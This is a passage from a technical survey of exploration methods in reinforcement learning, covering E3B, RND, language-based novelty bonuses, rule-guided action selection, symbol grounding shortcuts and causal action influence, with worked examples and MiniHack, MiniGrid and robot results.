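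They also report that similarity for positions and the score of the global bonus both fell as the number of maps rose. Similarity was 1 with one map, 0.465 with three, 0.358 with five and 0.278 with ten. With three maps, two random draws give the same map a third of the time, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.198 = 0.465, where 0.198 is the similarity between different maps. The same calculation gives the figures for five and ten maps. Similarity therefore fell only because the agent met the same map less often, so these figures can't show whether the score fell because of lower similarity or because there were more maps.

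A designer also can't usually compute the values before solving the task. The study calculated the values for positions by searching each map for the shortest path to the goal. But a rough judgement may be enough, since someone who knows a little about MiniHack can guess that opening a door is useful on most maps and standing at column 10, row 5 is not.

### E3B, a learned alternative

In 2022, Henaff and colleagues proposed Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses (E3B) so that a designer would not have to choose a feature. E3B gives the whole observation to a network and trains it with an inverse model, as ICM does, to produce a vector φ(s). It then compares this vector with all earlier ones in the episode:

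intrinsic reward = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s)

C = λI + the sum of φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ over earlier states sᵢ in the episode

The matrix C records how far the earlier vectors extended in each direction. I is the identity matrix. The constant λ, which was 0.1 in the experiments, ensures that C has an inverse.

In the simplest case, each state is represented by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that state's coordinate and 0 in all others. Suppose an agent has visited state A three times, state B once and state C never. The matrix has 3.1, 1.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The agent's reward is 1/3.1 = 0.32 for its next visit to A, 1/1.1 = 0.91 for a visit to B and 1/0.1 = 10 for a visit to C. Apart from λ, the reward is one divided by the episodic count.

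With learned vectors, E3B can also give a sensible reward for a state that has never occurred before. If the earlier vectors were (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), the diagonal entries of the matrix are 8.1 and 1.1. A new vector (1, 0) then earns a reward of 1/8.1 = 0.12, while (0, 1), which has the same length, earns 1/1.1 = 0.91. The first earns less because the agent has already explored widely in its direction. A turn counter does little harm if the network leaves it out of the vector. Training with the inverse model does little to make the network include the counter, because it rises in the same way after most actions and so barely helps to predict which action the agent took.

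E3B measures how unusual a state is within the episode. It does not subtract the state before an action from the state after it, so it isn't a direct measure of effect. An agent can earn reward just by walking somewhere new. E3B is related to effects through its inverse model, which encourages features that help identify what the agent did.

Over all 16 MiniHack tasks, E3B clearly outperformed ICM, RND, RIDE and every version of NovelD, with five runs of 50 million steps per task. Unlike any hand-chosen feature, it did well on both navigation and skill tasks. Replacing the inverse model's features with those of a random network or of the policy network made the results significantly worse, and so did computing the matrix over all of training. E3B also worked with images in the Habitat simulator, where agents trained only on its reward saw much more of unfamiliar buildings than agents trained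 with ICM, RND or NovelD.

### Combining E3B with RND

E3B is purely episodic, so it should have trouble where a global count is needed. Henaff and colleagues confirmed this in 2023 on Montezuma's Revenge, which has the same layout in every episode. RND did well there and E3B did poorly. They then multiplied the two bonuses:

intrinsic reward = E3B bonus × RND error

On the 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying the E3B and RND bonuses gave a significantly higher median score than E3B alone and solved most of the tasks. Multiplying E3B by NovelD's global term gave a similar improvement, but adding a global bonus to E3B gave no meaningful gain, probably because global bonuses shrink during training while episodic ones reset each episode. Suppose two states both have an E3B bonus of 0.5, and their RND errors have fallen to 0.01 and 0.001. The sums, 0.510 and 0.501, are almost equal, but the first product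 is ten times the second.

The product almost matched RND on Montezuma's Revenge. In Habitat it did better than RND but worse than E3B alone, so a designer who knows how much the environments have in common can still do better by choosing one bonus instead of the product.

### Is it better to choose the features or learn them?

There is a strong case for choosing features by hand when the designer knows the task. Counting messages scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the unlimited maps of KeyRoom and MultiRoom, and it required no trained network to compute the bonus. Symbols also make failures easier to understand. Henaff and colleagues traced the failure of map counts to a single changed door symbol, which would be difficult with a vector of several hundred unnamed numbers.

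The case for E3B is that the same algorithm worked on tasks that needed opposite features. An agent that must cross several rooms and then use a wand would need both positions and messages, and a designer might not know that in advance. Counting the two together could work, but each added feature multiplies the number of combinations that look new, as the doors did for map counts.

E3B's results on the skill tasks still depended on people knowing which actions mattered. The full set of 78 actions includes many that produce a new message without changing the game, such as trying to pay a shopkeeper who isn't there. Henaff and colleagues found that agents with message counts learned to collect these messages, and E3B agents behaved similarly. They suspect that the inverse model kept the messages because the messages reveal which action the agent took. No method solved the skill tasks until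 the researchers removed the unnecessary actions.

The count bonus that Viteri and colleagues analysed has the same weakness, because it rewards the alarm machine's live display more than the one informative inspection. A reward based on effects could ignore the shopkeeper message if it checked whether anything else in the game had changed. But it would then need a list of the changes that matter, which is again a choice of features.

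E3B may also have trouble with noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) argues that a bonus based on similarity to earlier states lets an agent reliably escape random distractions only once its memory of the episode is varied enough.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CAE* (Li, 2025) tests whether an agent can explore without a separate network. Most reinforcement learning agents already train a network to estimate the value of states, and CAE applies a formula much like E3B's to the vectors inside that network. A second version, CAE+, adds a small inverse model, which increases the agent's size by 0.8%, compared with 65% for E3B. Li compared the methods on nine MiniHack tasks, with three runs each.

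| Task | E3B | CAE | CAE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rooms | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 4 rooms, locked doors | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 6 rooms | 0.75 | −0.46 | 0.94 |
| 6 rooms, locked doors | −0.31 | −0.37 | 0.77 |
| 10 rooms, open doors | 0.71 | −0.84 | 0.86 |
| Freeze with a horn | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Freeze with a random item | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Freeze with a wand | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Crossing lava | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

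CAE+ beat E3B on every task. CAE, which has no inverse model, was the best of the three on all the Freeze tasks but failed in the larger chains of rooms. Li suggests that the value network had too little reward to learn from in those rooms. The best learned representation also depended on the task, although CAE+ was never far below 0.65.

These agents trained for 20 to 30 million steps, about half as long as in 2022, so E3B might have caught up on some tasks with more training. Li did not test the product of E3B and RND, or counts of positions and messages, so it is unclear whether CAE+ would beat a bonus based on a well-chosen symbol. Li's pseudocode never resets the matrix between episodes, which would make the bonus global. If the MiniHack runs followed the pseudocode, their success is surprising, because E3B did much worse without the reset.

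Agents can also do better on such tasks by sharing what they have learned. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (2025) trained agents on 14 small-room MiniHack MultiRoom tasks, with each task worth 1 point. Agents that exchanged policies reached a combined score of 9.04, compared with 3.96 for agents that worked alone.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested E3B and NovelD in other grid worlds. They note that E3B's bonus approximates an episodic count of positions in this kind of navigation. E3B may therefore learn much the same feature that a designer would pick by hand.

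They also found that the benefit of a bonus depends on the agent's memory. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sends it back. E3B raised the success rate from 16% to 56% for agents with one recent type of memory network, but only from 14% to 17% for agents with an LSTM, an older type. Henaff and colleagues used an LSTM in all their MiniHack agents, so their comparisons may understate how much the same bonuses help agents with better memory. When the task itself rewarded each step along the path, E3B lowered the success rate of agents with the newer network from 75% to 61%, while NovelD, which gives a bonus only on first visits, left it about the same.

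## Combining symbolic and neural exploration signals

An agent can receive two exploration bonuses at once, one for states that look new to a neural network and one for events that have a description, such as "you kill the minotaur". In MiniHack, counts of positions worked on the navigation tasks and counts of messages worked on the skill tasks, so a sum of two such bonuses might work on both kinds of task. Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) tested such a sum, called L-NovelD, in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*.

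### How L-NovelD adds the two bonuses

L-NovelD needs an annotator, a function that supplies a description whenever there is something to describe. In MiniHack, the game's own messages serve as the descriptions. For MiniGrid, Mu and colleagues used a program that emits a message when the agent completes an action, such as "pick up the key" or "open the red door". It can emit 652 different messages, but most tasks require only 6 to 12.

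The reward is

intrinsic reward = state bonus + λ × message bonus

Both bonuses follow NovelD, which rewards a rise in RND error on the first visit to a state in an episode. The state bonus counts a state as visited if the agent has already been in that position. The message bonus has its own RND network, which takes only the message as input.

The next table uses λ = 1 and invented novelty values. The state's novelty rises from 0.2 to 0.3 when the agent steps onto a new cell. A blank message has a novelty of 0.1, and the message "pick up the key" has 0.9.

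| Event | State bonus | Message bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping onto a new cell, no message | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Picking up the key for the first time | 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Picking up the key again | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first pick-up earns no state bonus because the agent hasn't moved, but the message bonus makes it worth eight times as much as a step.

Separate bonuses let the designer choose how much to reward a new message. A single RND network that received both the state and the message would produce one prediction error, and a new message might barely change it if the map made up most of the input. When Mu and colleagues tested this merged version, it worked well in MiniGrid but did worse than L-NovelD in MiniHack. They think a designer could in principle fix it by changing how much of the input each part takes up, but this is less direct than setting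 a weight on a separate bonus.

The message bonus alone did worse than the full method in both MiniGrid and MiniHack. Messages can be rare, so an agent needs another incentive to keep moving until it triggers the next one.

Designers have to search for a good λ in each new environment. In MiniGrid, equal weights for the two bonuses worked best. In MiniHack, the message bonus had 50 times the weight of the state bonus, or 30 times in two of the tasks. These ratios don't measure how much more messages mattered than positions, because RND errors have no natural scale.

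### L-AMIGo, which turns messages into goals

Mu and colleagues also built L-AMIGo, in which one network, the teacher, sets goals for another, the student. Each goal is a message that some agent has already triggered during training, rather than a position on the grid as in the older method AMIGo. The student earns a reward of 1 for triggering the message again.

The teacher receives a reward of 0.7 if the student reaches the goal in more than a threshold number of steps, and −0.3 if the student gets there sooner or never does. The threshold rises by one step whenever the student completes ten goals in a row, so the teacher has to keep finding harder goals. Another network predicts which goals are possible in the current layout, since the student can't "go to the red door" if there isn't one. In one KeyCorridor task, the teacher started with "open the door", moved on to doors of particular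 colours and then to keys, and finally settled on picking up the ball, which was the actual task.

L-AMIGo requires the exact message it chose, so it handles synonyms poorly. It would treat "go to the door" and "approach the door" as different goals. The full game of NetHack has far too many messages for this approach.

### Results on 13 tasks

The researchers tested both methods on six MiniGrid tasks and seven MiniHack tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the average task reward after dropping the best and worst quarters of the runs. In River, the agent has to push boulders into the water to make a bridge. In Wand of Death, it must find a wand and use it to kill a minotaur, which is asleep in the medium version and hunts the agent in the hard one.

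| Task | NovelD | L-NovelD | AMIGo | L-AMIGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridor, small | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| KeyCorridor, medium | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| KeyCorridor, large | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| River | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Wand of Death, medium | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wand of Death, hard | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| MultiRoom with monsters and lava, 2 rooms | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
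| MultiRoom with monsters and lava, 4 rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| All 13 tasks | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Over all 13 tasks, L-NovelD scored 85% higher than NovelD, and L-AMIGo scored 47% higher than AMIGo. The gains were generally larger in larger environments. A bigger KeyCorridor has many more positions, but the agent still sees the same few messages about keys and doors. NovelD's score fell from 0.88 to zero as KeyCorridor grew, while L-NovelD's hardly changed. AMIGo was an exception, since it scored almost as well as L-AMIGo in the largest KeyCorridor.

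The size of the gains depends partly on the baselines. BeBold, the earlier version of NovelD, had solved every MiniGrid task in its original tests, including KeyCorridor, so NovelD's failures here are surprising and may reflect different settings. Five runs per task also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for L-AMIGo's 0.85 on the hard Wand of Death task runs from 0.00 to 0.90.

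In these experiments, the MiniGrid agents never received the messages as input, so they did not need the annotator after training. When Mu and colleagues added the messages to the agents' input, every method improved and the overall gains shrank to 46% for L-NovelD and 23% for L-AMIGo. Part of the original advantage therefore came from information that the baselines lacked. The MiniHack agents had the messages as input from the start, and the bonus still made a large difference.

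### What the messages contribute

Agents that received a fixed reward for every message did worse than agents with no bonus, and changing the size of the reward made no difference. These agents learned to trigger whatever message was easiest, for example by walking into the nearest wall in MiniHack or going to the nearest door in MiniGrid. In the Wand of Death tasks, an agent sees around 60 different messages, and only 5 to 10 of them help it succeed.

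L-NovelD handles this with novelty. The bonus for the message "that is a silly thing to zap" fell quickly during training because agents triggered it so often. Messages that agents could only get by killing the minotaur kept a high bonus for much longer. But novelty is only a rough guide to usefulness, since a rare but pointless message would also keep its bonus.

The researchers then tested whether the words themselves matter. They replaced each message with an arbitrary identifier, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. This removed any similarity between the messages that the network could use. L-NovelD's performance did not change significantly. Most of its gain therefore comes from grouping states, since picking up a red key always produces the same identifier, wherever the key is and whatever the room looks like.

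L-AMIGo lost more, scoring 0.20 lower with identifiers than with real messages, which is most of its 0.27 lead over AMIGo. This makes sense because its student has to learn how to reach each goal, and a student that can already go to the yellow door can learn to reach the red one faster if the two goals look similar.

If messages help exploration by grouping similar events, it matters that Mu and colleagues did some of that grouping by hand in MiniHack. They replaced all numbers in messages with the letter N, so that two flint stones and three flint stones gave the same message. Otherwise, picking up one more stone could have counted as a new event each time. They also removed random names and limited each environment to 100 different messages. The MiniGrid program groups events at two levels. Opening a red door produces both "open the door" and "open the red door", and L-NovelD averages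 the two bonuses.

### Rules that steer the choice of action

Symbols can also guide exploration without changing the reward. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses logical rules to influence which action the agent tries. Its method, SR-DQN, builds on DQN, a standard algorithm in which a network estimates each action's Q-value, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action. DQN picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. Training starts with a high ε and gradually lowers it.

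For DoorKey, the rules tell the agent to pick up a key that matches the door if its hands are empty, to open a locked door if it carries the matching key, and to go to the goal once the way is open. SR-DQN uses them in two places:

1. When the agent explores at random, each recommended action gets a weight of ρ and every other action gets 1 − ρ. The agent then picks an action with a probability proportional to its weight. If no rule applies, all actions are equally likely.
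2. When the agent follows its Q-values, the algorithm first multiplies each one by 1 + ε × weight.

The researchers set ρ to 0.8. If the rules recommend one of five actions, the weights are 0.8 for that action and 0.2 for each of the others, so the agent picks the recommended action half the time instead of a fifth of the time. If the rules recommend picking up the key, and the network gives that action a Q-value of 0.50 and moving forward 0.60, then with ε at 0.5 the adjusted values are 0.50 × 1.4 = 0.70 and 0.60 × 1.1 = 0.66, so the agent picks up the key. With ε at 0.3, they are 0.62 and 0.64, so the agent moves forward. The rules lose influence as ε falls during training.

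When Q-values are negative, multiplying has the side effect of putting recommended actions at a disadvantage. A value of −0.10 would drop to −0.14 for a recommended action but only to −0.11 for any other. DoorKey has no negative rewards, so this can only happen there when the network's estimates are wrong, but it would matter in a task with penalties.

In earlier research, a program had learned the DoorKey rules on a 5 × 5 grid with one key. Veronese and colleagues applied them to larger grids with extra keys of the wrong colour, with five runs per method. On an 8 × 8 grid with one key, SR-DQN did no better than plain DQN. With two or four keys, SR-DQN's average return was more than twice that of DQN. On a 16 × 16 grid with one or two keys, only SR-DQN achieved an acceptable return, and with four keys every method did badly. Checking the rules added at most about 5% to the training time.

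Adjusting the Q-values gave nearly the full benefit by itself. Biasing the random actions helped less overall but sped up progress at the very start. Performance dropped when ρ was close to 1, because the agent then relied too much on rules from a simpler task. It also dropped when ρ was 0.5 or lower. At 0.5 all actions have the same weight, so the rules have no effect, and below 0.5 the algorithm steers the agent away from the actions the rules recommend.

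In DoorKey, ε stopped falling at 0.3, so the rules kept some influence throughout training. Lower final values gave worse results. Similarly, phasing out language-based guidance during training did not always help in *Language Guided Exploration for RL Agents in Text Environments* (2024), where the guidance raised the average return from 0.17 to 0.23 and improved 18 of 30 tasks.

### A planner that pays for each completed subgoal

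Ye, Arenz and Kersting (2025), in *Learning from Less*, put the rules into the reward instead. Their system, Dylan, is a symbolic planner that works out a sequence of subgoals and rewards the agent for reaching them in order. Its rules describe how high-level actions change the symbolic state. For example, "get key" leads from having no key to having one. When the agent reaches the next subgoal in the plan, it earns

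subgoal reward = max(λ − steps taken / steps allowed, 0)

Here λ is a constant set by the designer, unrelated to the weight in L-NovelD. Suppose λ is 0.5, an episode can last 1,000 steps and the plan is to get the key, open the door and reach the goal. Getting the key at step 100 earns 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and opening the door at step 300 earns 0.2. Picking up the key a second time earns nothing, because the next subgoal is then to open the door. This prevents the repeated pick-ups that RIDE only makes less rewarding. With λ below 1, however, subgoals reached late in the episode earn nothing, so an untrained agent may get no help when help is most needed.

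A second version also gives feedback between subgoals. At every step, the planner estimates the probability that each possible plan will succeed, and the reward depends on the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. If two plans have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and picking up the key raises the first to 0.7, the logarithm rises from −0.69 to −0.11. The researchers subtract a constant so that this part of the reward is always negative. Otherwise the agent could get more reward by wandering than by finishing the episode.

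Ye and colleagues tested Dylan in DoorKey with two standard learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, using three runs each. Both learned faster with the planner's rewards on a 12 × 12 grid. On a 16 × 16 grid, PPO learned a successful policy only with Dylan. On an 8 × 8 grid, the version with feedback at every step learned slightly faster than the simpler one. The researchers did not compare Dylan with any other exploration bonus, so the tests only show that it works better than no bonus.

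These results seem to conflict with those for SR-DQN. Veronese and colleagues compared their method with reward machines, which also reward an agent for completing the stages of a task, and found that agents using reward machines learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. But the two teams used different learning algorithms and versions of DoorKey, and neither tested the other's method, so it is unclear whether rules are more useful for setting the reward or for choosing actions.

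SR-DQN leaves the reward unchanged, so a bad rule mainly wastes the agent's time, whereas Dylan's rewards add to the task reward and can in principle change which policy is best. The DoorKey maps in these tests had two routes to the goal, one through an open blue door and one through a locked red door. If the planner chose the red door, the agent would earn extra reward for getting the key and unlocking the door, even if the blue route was shorter.

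Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a score Φ, called its potential, and the agent earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. If holding the key raises the potential from 0.3 to 0.5 and γ is close to 1, the agent earns about 0.2 by picking it up and loses about 0.2 by dropping it, so it gains nothing by repeating the two. *Reward-Zero* (2026) bases its potential on how similar a description of the scene is to a description of the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds on the same idea with a model that handles both images and text. But similarity between texts can be misleading. "The agent stands at the locked door" may look closer to "the agent is through the door" than "the agent holds the key" does, although getting the key is the real progress.

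### Wrong and incomplete rules

A rule that is correct for one quantity can be harmful when an algorithm applies it to another. *SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid where the reward was 1 for eating a cross, −1 for eating a circle and 0 for eating a square. The agent learned to recognise the shapes and predict the immediate reward for each move. The researchers then added a logical rule to its training that an action with a higher immediate reward than another should also have a higher Q-value.

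This rule ignores everything after the next step. Suppose a circle blocks the way to three crosses. Eating the circle leads to a total of −1 + 3 = 2, but the rule still ranks this move below stepping onto an empty cell. After training, agents with the rule earned 53% of the highest possible score on average, against 66% for the same agents without it and 64% for an ordinary network with no symbols. The researchers suggest that ignoring later rewards may explain the lower score. The rule did make the agents more careful, and they almost never ate circles.

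In another version, the researchers trained the agent without the rule, then used the same predictions in a filter that blocked moves with a much lower immediate reward than the best one available. This agent scored 71%. Like the rule, the filter considers only immediate reward, but it couldn't distort what the network learned because it was added after training. Results were consistent across five runs of each version, but the researchers tested only one small environment.

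An agent can also correct its symbolic knowledge while acting. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, combine a symbolic planner with a neural network that controls movement. The planner uses its current map to pick the next subgoal, and the network tries to reach it. If the network fails, the planner marks that move as impossible and makes a new plan. In navigation tasks, this approach needed much less experience than methods that build a complete map before planning.

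An attempt can fail because there is a wall or because the network is bad at that movement. The planner can treat both cases alike, because a route the network can't follow is useless. But if the network is still learning, the planner may rule out routes that the network would soon be able to follow.

The planner can also use partial knowledge. Suppose it knows that exactly one of four passages is blocked. If the agent gets through the first, the blocked passage must be one of the other three, and if it can't, the other three must be open. Panda and colleagues developed a search method that lists every map that is still possible and looks for the plan that performs best on average across them. The full search quickly becomes too large, so in practice the method examines only the most promising plans.

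### Language models as annotators

L-NovelD and L-AMIGo assume an annotator that never gives a false description. Many games print messages that can serve as descriptions, but a robot's environment does not. Mu and colleagues point out that a designer could train a network on example descriptions to describe new states, although researchers often use a perfect annotator to produce those examples.

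An alternative is to combine a neural novelty bonus with a language model's rating of each new state, as Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) did with Llama 3.2 in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*. After each step, a program prompted the model with a description of the task and the objects the agent could see, and the model rated from 0 to 10 how much the new state helped. The agent received a weighted sum of the task reward, the novelty bonus and this rating. To save time, the program stored each rating and reused it whenever the same description came up.

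They tested this in DoorKey on an 8 × 8 grid, with three runs of the combined reward and three with the novelty bonus alone. Their results don't support their conclusion that the combination significantly improved performance. With novelty alone, one agent reached an average reward above 0.6, one reached between 0.2 and 0.4, and one learned nothing. With the combined reward, two agents reached between 0.3 and 0.5 and one mostly failed. The best run didn't use the language model, and three runs of each are far too few to compare the two methods when results vary this much.

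The rating is also poorly designed because it scores the current state instead of the change in state. If seeing the key rates 8 out of 10, the agent can earn that rating at every step by standing still and looking at it. Corcoll and colleagues raised the same objection to rewarding an agent for being next to a box it could push. Rewarding the agent for the increase in the rating would avoid this. Llama 3.2 is also weak by current standards, so a newer model might give better ratings.

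*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to set goals, much like the teacher in L-AMIGo. Given a description of the task and the earlier states and goals, the model writes the next goal in ordinary language. The agent then chooses actions based on the current state and this goal. Unlike L-AMIGo's teacher, a language model can suggest something no agent has done before. In practice, designers often restrict it to a list of valid instructions for the task, so someone still has to decide which goals to allow.

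Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o write Dylan's rules, then checked and corrected them by hand. The environment supplied the symbolic state directly, so the experiments didn't test whether a model could recognise a key in an image.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A system that learns its own symbols can satisfy every rule and still attach the symbols to the wrong things. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. In their main example, a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network predicts from camera images which of the two symbols are true, and it is trained only on whether the car should have stopped. It could label every pedestrian as a red light and still get every decision right. The mistake only shows up when the rules change, for instance if an ambulance may pass a red light as long as nobody is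 crossing.

In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) trained reinforcement learning agents that were given the structure of a task but not how its symbols appear in images. A reward machine breaks a task into stages and specifies which symbol moves the agent from one stage to the next. In the neural version, a network turns each image into a probability for every symbol, and the machine uses these to track the probability of each stage. If the network gives a 90% probability that the agent has reached the pickaxe, the machine moves 90% of the current stage's probability to the next stage. Training adjusts the network so that the predicted rewards match the real ones.

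Suppose the agent must visit a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it goes to a door. A network that swaps the two labels will record "pickaxe, then gem" as "gem, then pickaxe". If the agent earns the same reward for whichever item it reaches first, the swapped labels still predict every reward correctly on every route. More data can't reveal the mistake, because it follows from the task itself. Umili and colleagues developed what they believe is the first algorithm for finding all such cases, called shortcuts. It is about a thousand times faster than checking every possible way to reassign the labels, and it found very large numbers of shortcuts in tasks that researchers commonly use.

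Swapped labels do no harm as long as the task stays the same, but they become a problem when the agent moves on to a task that requires only the gem. How much they matter also depends on what the symbols are for. The identifier test suggests that swapped labels would hardly affect L-NovelD, because it only needs the same event to get the same label each time. If the network gave both events the same label, though, finding the gem would no longer count as new after finding the pickaxe. SR-DQN and Dylan need the right labels, because a rule about keys doesn't help an agent that mistakes the ball for a key.

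Sparse rewards make it harder for an agent to learn what the symbols mean, and the agent is meant to use those symbols to find rewards. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) builds on neural reward machines and trains agents on many tasks written in a logic for sequences of events. The agents learn the symbols from rewards and observations alone. In experiments, this approach had less difficulty with sparse rewards than the original neural reward machines did.

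The most reliable remedy is to label some examples. Marconato and colleagues describe a method that needs only a few labelled images per symbol, provided that the network represents images of the same thing similarly. Training the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols needs no labels and makes it less likely to merge a gem with a pickaxe, but it can't prevent the network from swapping the two, because the image can be reconstructed just as well from swapped symbols. Another method trains five to ten networks to find different readings that all fit the rules. Where the readings differ, the symbol is doubtful, and a person can label just those cases.

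Models trained on many captioned images can probably already tell a gem from a pickaxe, so they should be less prone to such mistakes. Marconato and colleagues expect this to help but advise caution, citing experiments in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. They also discuss research in which language models had to invent symbols and write programs with them. The models reached high accuracy even though some of the symbols did not match anything real.

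## Testing whether an action can affect an object

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced causal action influence, which measures how much the agent's choice of action in a given state alters what happens to an object in the next step. A robot arm has no influence over a block on the far side of the table, but gains some once its gripper can reach the block. An accurate description of the block's new position wouldn't show whether the arm could have moved it. The measure requires a factored state, in which each object has its own variables.

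### Deriving the measure

Suppose a program knows the current state and has to predict where the block will be next. The agent's influence over the block is the amount by which the prediction improves if the program also knows the action. In information theory, this is the mutual information between the action A and the object's next state S′, given the current state s. Mutual information is the average, over actions and next states, of

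ln [ p(s′, a | s) / (p(s′ | s) · p(a | s)) ]

The probability of an action and a next state together is p(s′ | s, a) · p(a | s), so p(a | s) cancels and leaves ln [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)]. Averaging this over next states for one fixed action gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaging over actions then gives

influence(s) = average over actions a of D( prediction knowing a ‖ prediction without knowing the action )

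In the next table, the agent has two equally likely actions, "left" and "right".

| Situation | Prediction knowing the action | Prediction without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block out of reach | stays, for both actions | stays | 0 |
| In contact, pushes always work | left: moves left; right: moves right | 50% left, 50% right | 0.69 |
| In contact, 20% of pushes go the wrong way | left: 80% left; right: 80% right | 50% left, 50% right | 0.19 |
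| Out of reach, block slides at random | 50% left, 50% right, for both actions | 50% left, 50% right | 0 |

In the second row, each outcome has a probability of 1 when the action is known and 1/2 when it isn't. The divergence is ln(1 ÷ 1/2) = ln 2 = 0.69 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) for both actions, so the average is also 0.69. In the last row, the block moves constantly, but the influence is zero because the action makes no difference. C-BET would count those movements as changes.

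The value is defined for a state, not for a particular action as Corcoll and Vicente's controlled effect is. An arm beside a block has influence in that state even if it moves away, because another action would have moved the block.

The average also depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the agent always pushes left, knowing the action adds nothing, and the formula gives zero. Seitzer and colleagues therefore treat all actions as equally likely. They prove that changing these probabilities doesn't affect whether the influence is zero, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. It does affect the size of the influence.

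### Estimating influence from a learned model

A robot has infinitely many possible actions and doesn't know the true probabilities. Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict the object's next position from the state and the action, as the mean and variance of a bell curve. To estimate the influence in a state, the program draws 64 random actions and predicts a curve for each. The average of the 64 curves is used as the prediction when the action is unknown. The program then calculates each curve's divergence from this average. The mean of the 64 divergences is the estimated influence, and it can't exceed ln 64, or about 4.2.

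The first experiment tested whether the estimate identifies the states in which the agent has influence. In one test environment, a simple simulation, an agent slides an object along a line by bumping into it. In the other, a simulated robot arm picks up and places a block. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks every state with influence above every state without it.

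| Method | Sliding object | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Contact sensor in the simulator | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Uncertainty about the object's next position | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights of a Transformer network | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The contact sensor probably did worse because an arm just short of the block can still hit it in the next step. The scores for the robot arm are less certain because the correct answers came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step.

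### Three uses in robot manipulation

The first use is as an intrinsic reward, which adds a bonus to the task reward in proportion to the agent's influence in the current state. With this bonus alone, the simulated arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air. When the agent also received a sparse task reward for placing the block, it reached a 60% success rate four times as fast as the same learner without the bonus. A bonus that was too large outweighed the task reward.

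The second use is to choose exploratory actions. The program draws 64 actions as before and takes the one whose prediction is farthest from the average. Suppose only one of ten actions would touch the block. The divergence is ln 10 = 2.30 for that action and ln(10/9) = 0.11 for the other nine, so the agent touches the block. However, the divergence is largest for unusual outcomes, which need not involve movement. If nine actions would push the block in the same way and one would miss it, the agent would choose the one that misses. In the experiments, 30% of the agent's moves were exploratory, and choosing them this way instead of at random made learning about twice as fast. Combining this method with the bonus worked better still. The combination also beat VIME, which rewards information gained about the environment, and, by a smaller margin, a bonus for disagreement among several models.

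The third use applies to the many algorithms that store past episodes and train on them repeatedly. It changes how often each episode is replayed, but not the reward or the agent's actions. Seitzer and colleagues rank the episodes by total influence and replay each one with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank. With three episodes, the one with the most influence gets 55% of the replays, the next 27% and the last 18%. On three manipulation tasks, agents reached a 60% success rate 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as with a standard method that favours episodes the agent predicted badly. The new method also matched or beat one that used the simulator's physics to calculate how much energy the arm transferred to the object. In one of the tasks, a rotating table carried the object, so movement alone was a poor sign of influence. With all three uses combined, agents reached a 95% success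 rate at picking and placing in 3,000 episodes.

These results, averaged over ten runs each, are strong evidence that the measure helps in tasks with one important object. But the designer must name that object and supply its coordinates, and the agent must observe the full state. The estimate also relies on the learned model, and Seitzer and colleagues found that networks sometimes failed to learn how actions affect objects. This is a particular problem early in training, when the agent has rarely touched the block and so has little data from which to learn that touching it has an effect.

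### CAIMAN and robots that push with their bodies

*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by giving the model some physics to start with. It trains a four-legged robot without an arm to push objects with its body. One network chooses the robot's velocity every 0.2 seconds, and another turns the velocity into leg movements. The first network's reward consists of a sparse task reward, a small penalty for abrupt changes and a bonus for influencing the object.

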